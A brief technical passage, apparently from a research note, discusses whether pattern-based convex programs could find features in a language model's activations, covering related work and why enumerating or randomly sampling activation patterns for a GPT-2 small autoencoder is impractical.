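As of October 2026, no published work appears to have used a pattern-based convex program to find features in a language model's activations. In related work, COALA trains a convex network on top of a frozen language model, but uses it to score answers. *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* recovers planted networks from random data, not from a language model's activations.

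Such a convex program is possible in principle, since a ReLU autoencoder is a two-layer network whose targets are its own inputs. Tang and colleagues' approximate loss fits this two-layer setting even more closely, because each true feature acts as one training example and their patterns become ordinary activation patterns. But an autoencoder for GPT-2 small has 768 outputs, so two units with the same pattern generally cannot be merged into one. With 65,024 tokens and 768 inputs plus a bias, the upper bound on the number of patterns is about 10^1810.

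Sampling patterns at random would not easily solve this problem. If the activations are centred on zero, a random direction without a bias is active on about half of the tokens. Most features researchers want to find are active on fewer than one token in a hundred, so the sampling method would need to favour patterns active on few tokens.
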